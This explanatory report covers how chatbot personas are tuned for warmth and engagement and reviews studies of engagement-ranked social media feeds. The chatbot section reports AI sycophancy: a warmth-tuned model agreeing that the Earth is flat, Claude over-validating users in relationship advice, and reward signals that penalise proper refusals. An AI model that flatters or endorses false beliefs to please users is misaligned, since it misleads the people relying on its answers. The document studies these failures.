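# Tuning chatbot personalities for engagement and its effect on harmful outputs

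## How chatbots get their personalities, and what engagement and harm mean here

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The companies that offer them also decide how friendly and blunt they sound and how readily they agree. Suppose a user writes that everything has been getting them down lately, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. One chatbot replies that there may be a misunderstanding, because the Earth is a sphere. The same chatbot, after extra training to sound warmer, says it is sorry the user feels that way and agrees that the Earth is flat. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) use these replies in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* to illustrate a pattern they measured across five models.

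The user in this exchange asked for nothing dangerous, and many people would find the second reply kinder, but it is wrong. Companies have a commercial reason to care which reply users like. "Appeal" here means how much users like a reply or a chatbot in the moment, whether or not it serves them. This raises the question of whether optimizing a chatbot for appeal predictably weakens its avoidance of harm and, if it does, which measurements would reveal the change before release.

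### How a persona is made

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes a new version of ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on good replies written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI checks the resulting model with automatic tests, trial conversations with in-house experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, with a focus on personality and helpfulness.

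Persona tuning is any change to a model's tone and manner that leaves it a general assistant, whether made by further training, instructions or steering. It differs from role-play, in which the model takes on a particular person's identity or a job such as tutor.

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on rewritten replies. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions. The instructions were to keep every factual detail the same, validate the user's feelings, and use empathy, reassurance, an inclusive "we" and the tone of someone writing to a trusted friend. The rewrites were meant to differ from the originals only in manner, and the team checked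 this by comparing a random 50 with the originals. The fine-tuned models' warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the rewritten replies and then levelled off.

A developer can instead start from a written description of the character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas. One statement for the humorous persona, for example, is about enjoying gentle teasing. They gave the statements to a larger model, which answered a set of prompts in character, while a smaller model answered the same prompts without the statements. They then trained the smaller model towards the larger model's answers and away from its own. Finally, they had the smaller model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and hold 2,000 conversations with itself, and fine-tuned it on both.

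With reinforcement learning on ratings, nobody needs to write the character down. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. In the standard form, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used for Meta's social chatbots, the reward model gives each reply a score r, and the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

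P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that raters prefer either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies with a high r. Since r is a single number, it doesn't separate the reasons for raters' preferences. If raters favour a reply partly because it is correct and partly because it flatters them, the chatbot can raise its score by being more accurate or more flattering.

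The easiest way to shape a chatbot's personality is through instructions. The developer writes a system prompt, a text placed before the user's first message that tells the model how to behave. Researchers can also add a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that strengthens or weakens a trait while the model runs. ChatGPT lets users pick a style. When a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that someone read an hour ago, the reply in the "Efficient" style is that an hour's silence is not unusual, while the reply in the "Friendly" style is that they probably are, and that this is no moral failing. According to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, the choice affects how ChatGPT communicates but doesn't change its safety rules. A common assumption in persona tuning is that a company can change a chatbot's manner without changing the substance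 of its answers, and much of the evidence on warmth bears on whether this is true.

In the last step, a company chooses between finished versions of the chatbot. In an A/B test, it randomly gives some users version A and others version B, then compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the versions.

### Where an engagement objective can enter

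An engagement objective is a training or selection target based on what users do, such as replying, rating, staying or returning. Meta deliberately uses one for its social chatbots, which play user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues aimed to raise the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement, and they measured both in seven-day A/B tests, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engages. If the period is a day, someone who chats on three days of the week counts as 3/7. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both. Neither metric measures whether replies were true or helpful, so Meta also ran separate safety classifiers and adversarial tests.

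Developers can introduce such a target at each step. In fine-tuning, it enters through the choice of examples. The Meta team generated several replies to each real user message, scored them partly on predictions of whether the user would keep chatting or give a thumbs up, and kept the best as training material. In reinforcement learning, the target enters as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then trained versions of Meta's assistant with an added weight of 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted chance that a user would put a heart emoji on the reply. OpenAI also included thumbs ratings among the rewards for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Developers can build the same target into a system prompt by keeping the wording that leads people to write more.

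A/B testing can select for engagement even when nobody has made it a goal. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares the practice to evolution, because updates may arise for any reason but only those that keep users survive. Suppose a company tests ten versions that happen to differ slightly in how readily they agree with users, and users return slightly more often to the agreeable ones. A team that releases the version with the best return rate will tend to release one that agrees more than average, and the next round starts from there. The essay lists other habits that could spread this way, including suggesting a follow-up question after a complete answer, avoiding "I don't know" in case the user tries a competitor, and tolerating emotional attachment. It also says that the pressure is weak, because each test yields one bit of information (whether to release), and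 that it probably hadn't shaped models much by the time the essay was written. The essay's claim that retention is the main measure in these tests is an inference. The measures OpenAI itself names are thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

### What the signals miss

Ratings are the most direct signal, but they are rare. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, and that hearts are concentrated on encouraging messages and goodbyes. The model they trained to predict hearts sometimes gave proper refusals low scores and was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Similarly, users of Meta's characters often gave no thumbs up when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, but gave one at the end of the conversation, where flattery is common.

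If engagement is measured by message count, or by whether the user writes again within ten minutes, more conversation counts as better. But people also write again because the first answer was unclear, and stop because it was complete. Wording alone can plausibly raise these numbers, since a closing line that hints at something more gives users a reason to send another message whether or not they need to. OpenAI has been cutting such "teaser-style" phrasing from GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*.

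Session length has the same flaw, which theorists had identified for media platforms before chatbots became popular. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want. In the model, users can have long sessions but get very little out of them, and a platform can steadily raise engagement until people abruptly quit.

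OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success, arguing that less time in the product often means it worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that they find the product useful. That is often right, but someone who comes back every day out of loneliness or habit adds just as much to the count. Return visits are also slow to observe, and Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals are harder to predict from individual replies.

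### What people choose and what they say they want

All these signals record revealed preferences, or what people's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the two in data from 1,396 people, who first said how much seven qualities of an AI reply mattered to them and then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave helpfulness an average importance of 90 and factual, informative content 89. But among replies to the same prompt, the ratings tracked features people had not been asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, at least as strongly as they tracked text-based measures of the qualities people had said mattered.

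People do seem to have some idea of what they want. Participants who gave a quality more weight favoured models that other participants perceived as strong in it, and those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. But training on ratings is difficult because people rate their impression of quality. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite found that readers judge assertive replies to be more factual than they are, so a confident tone can raise a reply's rating without making it more accurate. The ratings date from late 2023, and the exact weights may well differ for current models.

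Neither people's clicks nor their survey answers settle what is in their interests. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose judging chatbots that give life advice by outcomes such as less regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs, which may appear only days or weeks later. More engagement is not necessarily bad by that standard. In the model of *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, some changes to content that raise engagement make users happier and others make them less happy, so the effect on users depends on which kind of change a company's optimization finds first.

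### The three parts of harm avoidance

Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it would be dangerous. Maiya and colleagues asked several personas of one small model where to buy steroids. The caring, casual, sarcastic, protective and poetic personas all declined, each in its own style. The poetic one, for example, used the image of rivers carving stone.

Avoiding harm also means not endorsing false beliefs or harmful plans. The flat-Earth reply endorses a false belief, though little is at stake. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives more serious examples, such as agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only the user's side, or calling it a good decision to quit a job tomorrow without a plan. An automatic grader found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance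 from Claude, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's first answer and 9% when they did not. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness and empathy, together with hearing only one side, makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when users push back.

The remaining part is to avoid manipulating users or fostering dependence. A chatbot fails at this if it steers someone to a paid plan without mentioning a free alternative, or encourages a lonely user to drop their friends for its company. Dependence is easier to see in people's lives than in any one reply, so researchers in a four-week trial asked nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users about loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes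 the trial.

One part of safety can weaken while another holds, because each depends on different cues and companies train and test for them separately. A request for a weapon is usually recognizable as dangerous, and developers have large collections of such requests to train on. A false belief can appear in a harmless question, which the chatbot should answer with a correction, not a refusal. Dependence can build over weeks even though each reply looks fine. The safety tests that could block a ChatGPT release in spring 2025 dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. A model could pass those tests and still tell a sad user that the Earth is flat. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer refused harmful requests about as often as the originals but made more errors. Refusals can weaken too. Users seldom put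 a heart on a refusal, so a reward based on hearts discourages refusing, and the Meta team relied on a separate safety reward to counter this.

### Warmth, sycophancy and engagement

Public discussion of friendly chatbots often confuses these three. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which replies lead users to infer good intentions, by signalling friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating users when accuracy or their interests call for something else. Anderson and colleagues place the boundary between supporting a person's feelings and endorsing their claim. If a user who is having a hard time says the Earth is flat, the reply "I'm sorry things are so hard at the moment, and no, the Earth is round" is warm without being sycophantic, while a bare "Correct" would be sycophantic and rather cold.

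Engagement is what the user does next, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to warmth or agreement. In a seven-day test, engagement breadth rose by 1.7% when Meta's characters began to generate pictures on request. Warmth may still produce sycophancy, and sycophancy may still keep people coming back, but these are separate causal claims and each needs its own evidence.

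## What engagement ranking amplifies on social media

Social media companies ranked posts by predicted engagement for years before anyone tuned a chatbot's personality, and researchers have tested the effects on real users. They usually compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Much of the best evidence comes from Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, because it let users choose between the two feeds and published its ranking formula.

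### How a feed scores a post

An engagement-ranked feed starts with a pool of candidate posts, some of them from accounts the user doesn't follow. For each post, a model that has learned from users' past behaviour estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top:

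score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(repost) × P(repost) + …

Most major platforms use this design, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, but Twitter was the first to publish its formula, in March 2023. The company soon revised the weights to 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

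Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. With these three weights, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.07, or about 0.13. An infuriating political post might have a 2% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 3% chance of a reply, which gives about 0.43. Because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one, the political post ranks first, even though the user is five times less likely to like it.

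Replies are rarer than likes, so their predicted probabilities are small and need a larger weight to affect the score. The weights therefore don't show that Twitter considered one reply as valuable as 27 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's more recent code, makes this point about the current weights. X released those weights in August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The system now predicts about sixty actions. A like still has a weight of 0.5, while a reply has 5, copying the link has 20, and reporting the post has −234. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report a post therefore lowers its score by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

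The formula takes displeasure into account only when users are likely to act on it by muting, blocking, reporting or asking for less of the same. If a post makes someone angry enough to argue, the predicted reply raises its score. Outsiders can't determine from the weights alone how often this happens, because it also depends on users' behaviour and on models that the company keeps private, so researchers have to look at the feeds themselves.

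### Comparing two feeds for the same person

*Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. This doesn't show how much of the difference is due to ranking, since people who enjoy such attacks may follow the politicians who make them.

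*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this problem by comparing both feeds for the same person at the same time. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the ranking algorithm had chosen for each user, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that user followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order. For each post, they judged the author's emotions and said how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also judged the post's leaning and whether it was hostile to the other side, and said how it affected their view of each side.

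Posts in the engagement-ranked feed were more partisan than those in the chronological feed and expressed more animosity towards a political out-group, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and participants' views of their own political out-group were worse by 0.17 standard deviations.

A standard deviation measures how far a set of numbers typically spreads around its average. Here, the numbers are each participant's average answers across their chronological posts. For animosity, the standard deviation was about 13 percentage points, so an increase of 0.24 standard deviations is about 3 points. The share of posts expressing animosity rose from 8.5% to 11.6%, or from about one post in twelve to one in nine. Expressed anger rose by about a fifth of a step on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely". People's views of the other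 side changed by only about a twenty-fifth of a step per post.

The effects were larger among political posts, where expressed anger rose by 0.75 standard deviations and the anger readers felt rose by 0.37. Readers reported more happiness with the ranked feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The team had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to select algorithms that keep users, and pleasant feelings should bring people back.

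Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a more recent study that also found that X's feed treats outrage as a sign of interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that self-identified Democrats got more "ragebait" than others, although the reason is unclear.

### Whether users wanted these posts

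Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. But when Milli and colleagues asked users how much they liked the posts, users rated the ranked ones only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. For political posts, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Participants wanted most of what they saw in either feed. Even the ranked political posts averaged about 0.47 on a scale where "yes" was 1, "indifferent" was 0 and "no" was −1, compared with 0.52 for political posts in the chronological feed. The algorithm seems to have been reasonably good at finding posts that users valued in general, but worse than chronological order at choosing political ones.

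Ranking posts by what users say they want might reduce this problem, but it may also show them more of what they already agree with. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty posts each person had judged and kept the ten that person most wanted. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

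That result is limited because the algorithm had already picked about half of the twenty posts for engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if a larger pool contained more of them. Breaking ties in favour of posts without out-group animosity sharply reduced hostility without increasing posts from the reader's own side.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The audit measured reactions to single posts, and those reactions may fade within minutes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested weeks of exposure by randomly assigning active X users in the United States to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid participants to stay on their assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

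Before the study, about 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the team could run two experiments at once. One compared chronological-feed users who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off, and the other compared algorithmic-feed users who switched it off with those who kept it on. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
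|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those on the right are. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when people switched the algorithm on. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

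A small sample can't explain why switching off had no effect. That comparison included about 3,760 people, three times as many as the other comparison, so a reversal as large as the original shift would very probably have been visible.

The team also recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some of the participants. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while posts by news organizations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Entertainment accounts gained the most, rising from 42.4% to 51.6%, so much of what this algorithm amplified had nothing to do with politics.

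Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched the algorithm on discovered and followed conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so it would keep showing these activists after a switch back. To check this, the team compared the chronological feeds participants would have seen at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had not.

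Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release, goes further and describes the political effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed. But this is an inference from comparing two groups, because the experiment didn't switch the same people to the algorithmic feed and back. The groups differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry in the results, but people who change a default setting may also react differently to what they read.

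### Why the 2020 Meta experiments found no change in attitudes

The X result was surprising because earlier, larger experiments had found nothing similar. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Users spent much less time on the platforms, and the content of their feeds changed substantially, but their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources didn't detectably change attitudes either.

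The simplest explanation for the studies' different results is that the Meta team only switched the algorithm off. When Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, they also found no effect on attitudes. If years of algorithmic ranking had already shaped users' opinions and the accounts they followed, three months without it might change little. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody tested the reverse on Meta's platforms by switching the algorithm on for people new to it.

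The platforms also differ. X is unusually political, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023. Elon Musk's purchase of X in 2022 may have strengthened this bias, but it can't be the only cause. Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points to a study from before the takeover in which Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. An algorithm that promotes both sides' content equally could leave average opinion unchanged even if it affected individual users.

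The results of the two experiments are also more alike than their main findings suggest. Switching on X's algorithm had no effect on party identification or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one. It did change opinions about policy priorities and events in the news, but such opinions are probably easier to change in seven weeks than party loyalty.

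### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour posts that start conversations between friends and family over videos and articles that people scroll past. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but argued that the time would be more valuable. To rank posts this way, Facebook had to use actions it could count, such as comments, reactions and reshares, and people also comment on posts that make them furious.

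When Twitter published its first set of weights five years later, former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen saw a strong resemblance to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula. Replies dominated Twitter's formula much as they had Facebook's, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

Most of the evidence of harm from the 2018 change comes from internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2021. In them, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people, and some European parties told the company that they had made their posts more negative in response. The documents are good evidence of what employees saw and worried about, but weaker evidence that the change was the cause, since politics was also changing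 in those years and parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. The 2020 experiments don't settle whether the change was the cause, because they compared the later Facebook feed with a chronological one, not with the pre-2018 ranking.

There is some controlled evidence for the mechanism. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) interpret the 2018 change as giving more weight to active engagement and increasing personalization. They built a small news platform where participants clicked on articles and could also "highlight" them, an action similar to liking or sharing. Each click moved an article up the list for later participants. In one version, all clicks counted equally and everyone saw the same ranking. In the other, highlights earned a large bonus, and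 the ranking depended strongly on what people with similar politics had chosen.

People with more extreme views highlighted more often, so in the second version their choices rose to the top. More moderate participants then saw those articles first and clicked on them more, although no one had chosen extremity as a goal. The experiment with people tested the two changes only together, and it measured what participants clicked on, not whether their opinions changed. It shows that a target like Facebook's can have the effect the internal documents describe, but not how large that effect was on Facebook.

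### Content shown and effects on people

The evidence is strongest on content. An audit can compare two feeds for the same person at the same moment, which shows directly what that person would otherwise have seen, and both Twitter studies from 2023 found that the algorithm favoured politically charged posts. But platforms differ. In the 2020 experiments, the algorithms showed users less political content and less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feeds did, although Facebook's algorithm also showed them more uncivil posts. The Twitter results therefore can't be assumed to apply to engagement ranking in general.

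The feed comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the engagement objective. The ranked feed included posts from accounts the user didn't follow, and Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes. Some of the extra anger could come from those accounts or from the boosted posts. Designers most need a comparison between an engagement objective and another objective applied to the same posts, and tests of alternative rankings come closer to that.

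Comparisons with a chronological feed could also understate how much engagement ranking affects content. If writers learn that anger spreads, they will write angrier posts, which will appear in chronological feeds too. An experiment that changes the feed for a few thousand people doesn't change everyone else's incentives, so it can't measure this effect on what people write. Users' choices of whom to follow also reflect years of algorithmic suggestions.

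Much less is known about effects on people. In the Twitter audit, participants thought slightly worse of the other side immediately after reading the ranked posts. Such reactions do not seem to accumulate. In the X experiment, seven weeks with the algorithm changed a combined measure of affective polarization and partisanship by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. People may forget most posts, or they may already have seen so many similar ones that a few more make little difference.

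Feeds may still influence such feelings. Affective polarization changed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), an experiment that directly raised or lowered the amount of hostile political content people saw. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less politically polarized, though quitting a platform removes far more than its ranking algorithm. The best evidence that ranking itself affects opinions is a shift of about a tenth of a standard deviation, on one platform in one summer, among people who had previously chosen to do without algorithmic ranking.

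## Whether feeds can be made less harmful without losing users

Platforms choose how to rank posts largely by testing which rankings people use most. If outrage helps keep people scrolling, they should spend less time on a feed with less of it. But some outrage may do little to keep them there. A formula that favors posts with angry replies will promote an infuriating post even to someone who would have stayed just as long without it, and a platform could drop such posts without reducing use. Researchers have tested these possibilities by changing what people see and recording how much they use the site.

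A small loss of use is hard to interpret, though. If a ranking already maximizes use, any change will reduce use, even one unrelated to harm, but a small change will reduce it only slightly. So even if a small reduction in harm causes little loss of use, a large reduction won't necessarily do the same.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight kinds of hostility, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days without changes,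 the extension pushed these posts far down one group's feeds and added more of them to another group's. Each group had its own control group.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder than theirs (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.8).

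An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), gives the engagement results. People shown fewer hostile posts had 1.49 sessions a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group. Their repost rate was 0.46%, compared with 0.74%, and their like rate was 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in time spent or posts written.

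That is weaker evidence than it may seem that a feed can be made less hostile without losing engagement. The like rate was about a sixth lower when participants saw fewer hostile posts, and both rates were higher in the group that saw more of them, as we would expect if reducing hostility also reduced engagement. With this many participants, it is hard to tell a moderate loss from none. The team had also asked participants to use X every day, so the number of sessions is little evidence of whether anyone would otherwise have stopped using it. However, hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, so X could perhaps replace some of them with moderate ones and lose little engagement.

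### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension handled the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people in the United States. The team randomly assigned each person either to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers:

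- *Uprank Bridging* moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, as scored by classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moves down insults, threats, moral outrage and the like.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that upset political expectations, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
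- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.012. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The index combines thermometer ratings of both parties with how comfortable people are having friends in each. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties' ratings narrowed by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, just short of significance. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term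 trend in the United States, where the gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year. About half of the narrowing seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

The table shows the effect of each ranking, with standard errors in brackets. Each day, participants spent about 8.5 minutes on the three sites in the browser and took about six actions, such as liking or sharing. The paper estimates combined time separately, so it doesn't equal the sum of the figures for the three platforms.

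| Ranking | Polarization (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | Combined (minutes a day) | Combined (actions a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (0.019) | −0.30 (0.17) | +0.15 (0.09) | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.26 (0.15) | +0.05 (0.16) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (0.017) | −0.37 (0.12) | +0.48 (0.09) | −0.22 (0.07) | −0.06 (0.15) | +0.19 (0.14) |
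| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (0.019) | −0.46 (0.09) | +0.36 (0.08) | −0.14 (0.08) | +0.06 (0.12) | +0.64 (0.17) |
| Add News | −0.044 (0.017) | −0.38 (0.10) | +0.19 (0.10) | −0.04 (0.06) | −0.03 (0.17) | −0.08 (0.15) |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (0.018) | +0.06 (0.09) | −0.51 (0.08) | +0.01 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.14) | −0.55 (0.17) |

Four of the five rankings reduced time on Facebook by between 5% and 8% and increased time on X by between 5% and 16%. The fifth, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X by about 17%. No ranking reduced combined time by more than 4%. The most promising ranking is probably Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which reduced polarization and left combined time roughly unchanged, although the data are compatible with anything from a 4% loss to a 3% gain.

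In the paper's headline figures, all rankings together changed time spent by −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (standard error 0.13), +0.32 on X (0.08) and −0.20 on Reddit (0.07). Actions changed by −0.24 a day on Facebook (0.10), +0.41 on X (0.09) and −0.04 on Reddit (0.04). These numbers are almost identical to the paper's results for the two Jigsaw-based rankings alone, so they may not cover all five rankings. The results for individual rankings are safer to rely on.

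The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team writes in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why the platforms differ. X's own ranking may not have been especially good at holding people's attention. That would fit with the Twitter audit, in which users liked the political posts the algorithm picked less than the newest posts from accounts they followed.

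Time on the site also doesn't measure all the drawbacks of the changed feeds. The team asked participants whether, in the past two weeks, each platform had given them something useful or a meaningful connection, or shown them something upsetting or bad for the world. An index of the answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations (standard error 0.012), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and news in an election season can be depressing. Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it did not measurably change. Neither did knowledge of the news, even with Add News, which was meant to improve it.

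### Enjoyable feeds and informative feeds

Bluesky lets outsiders write their own feed algorithms, so researchers can build a whole ranking instead of rearranging a company's. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady, in which 2,000 users each used one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users who post a lot.

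The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Users of the engagement-based feed did not differ significantly from users of the other two in how much they posted, liked and shared.

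Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) adds that hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic posts. A small group writes and responds to such posts, and an engagement formula then spreads them to everyone else. If other platforms work the same way, the drawbacks of showing fewer toxic posts would mostly affect a minority of users. The two accounts differ on how the diversified feed worked. Northwestern University says it made toxic posts less likely to appear, while Kellogg Insight says it only turned down the most extreme accounts, without assessing content. The researchers also built the engagement-based feed themselves, and a ranking that a large company has tuned for years would probably be harder to match.

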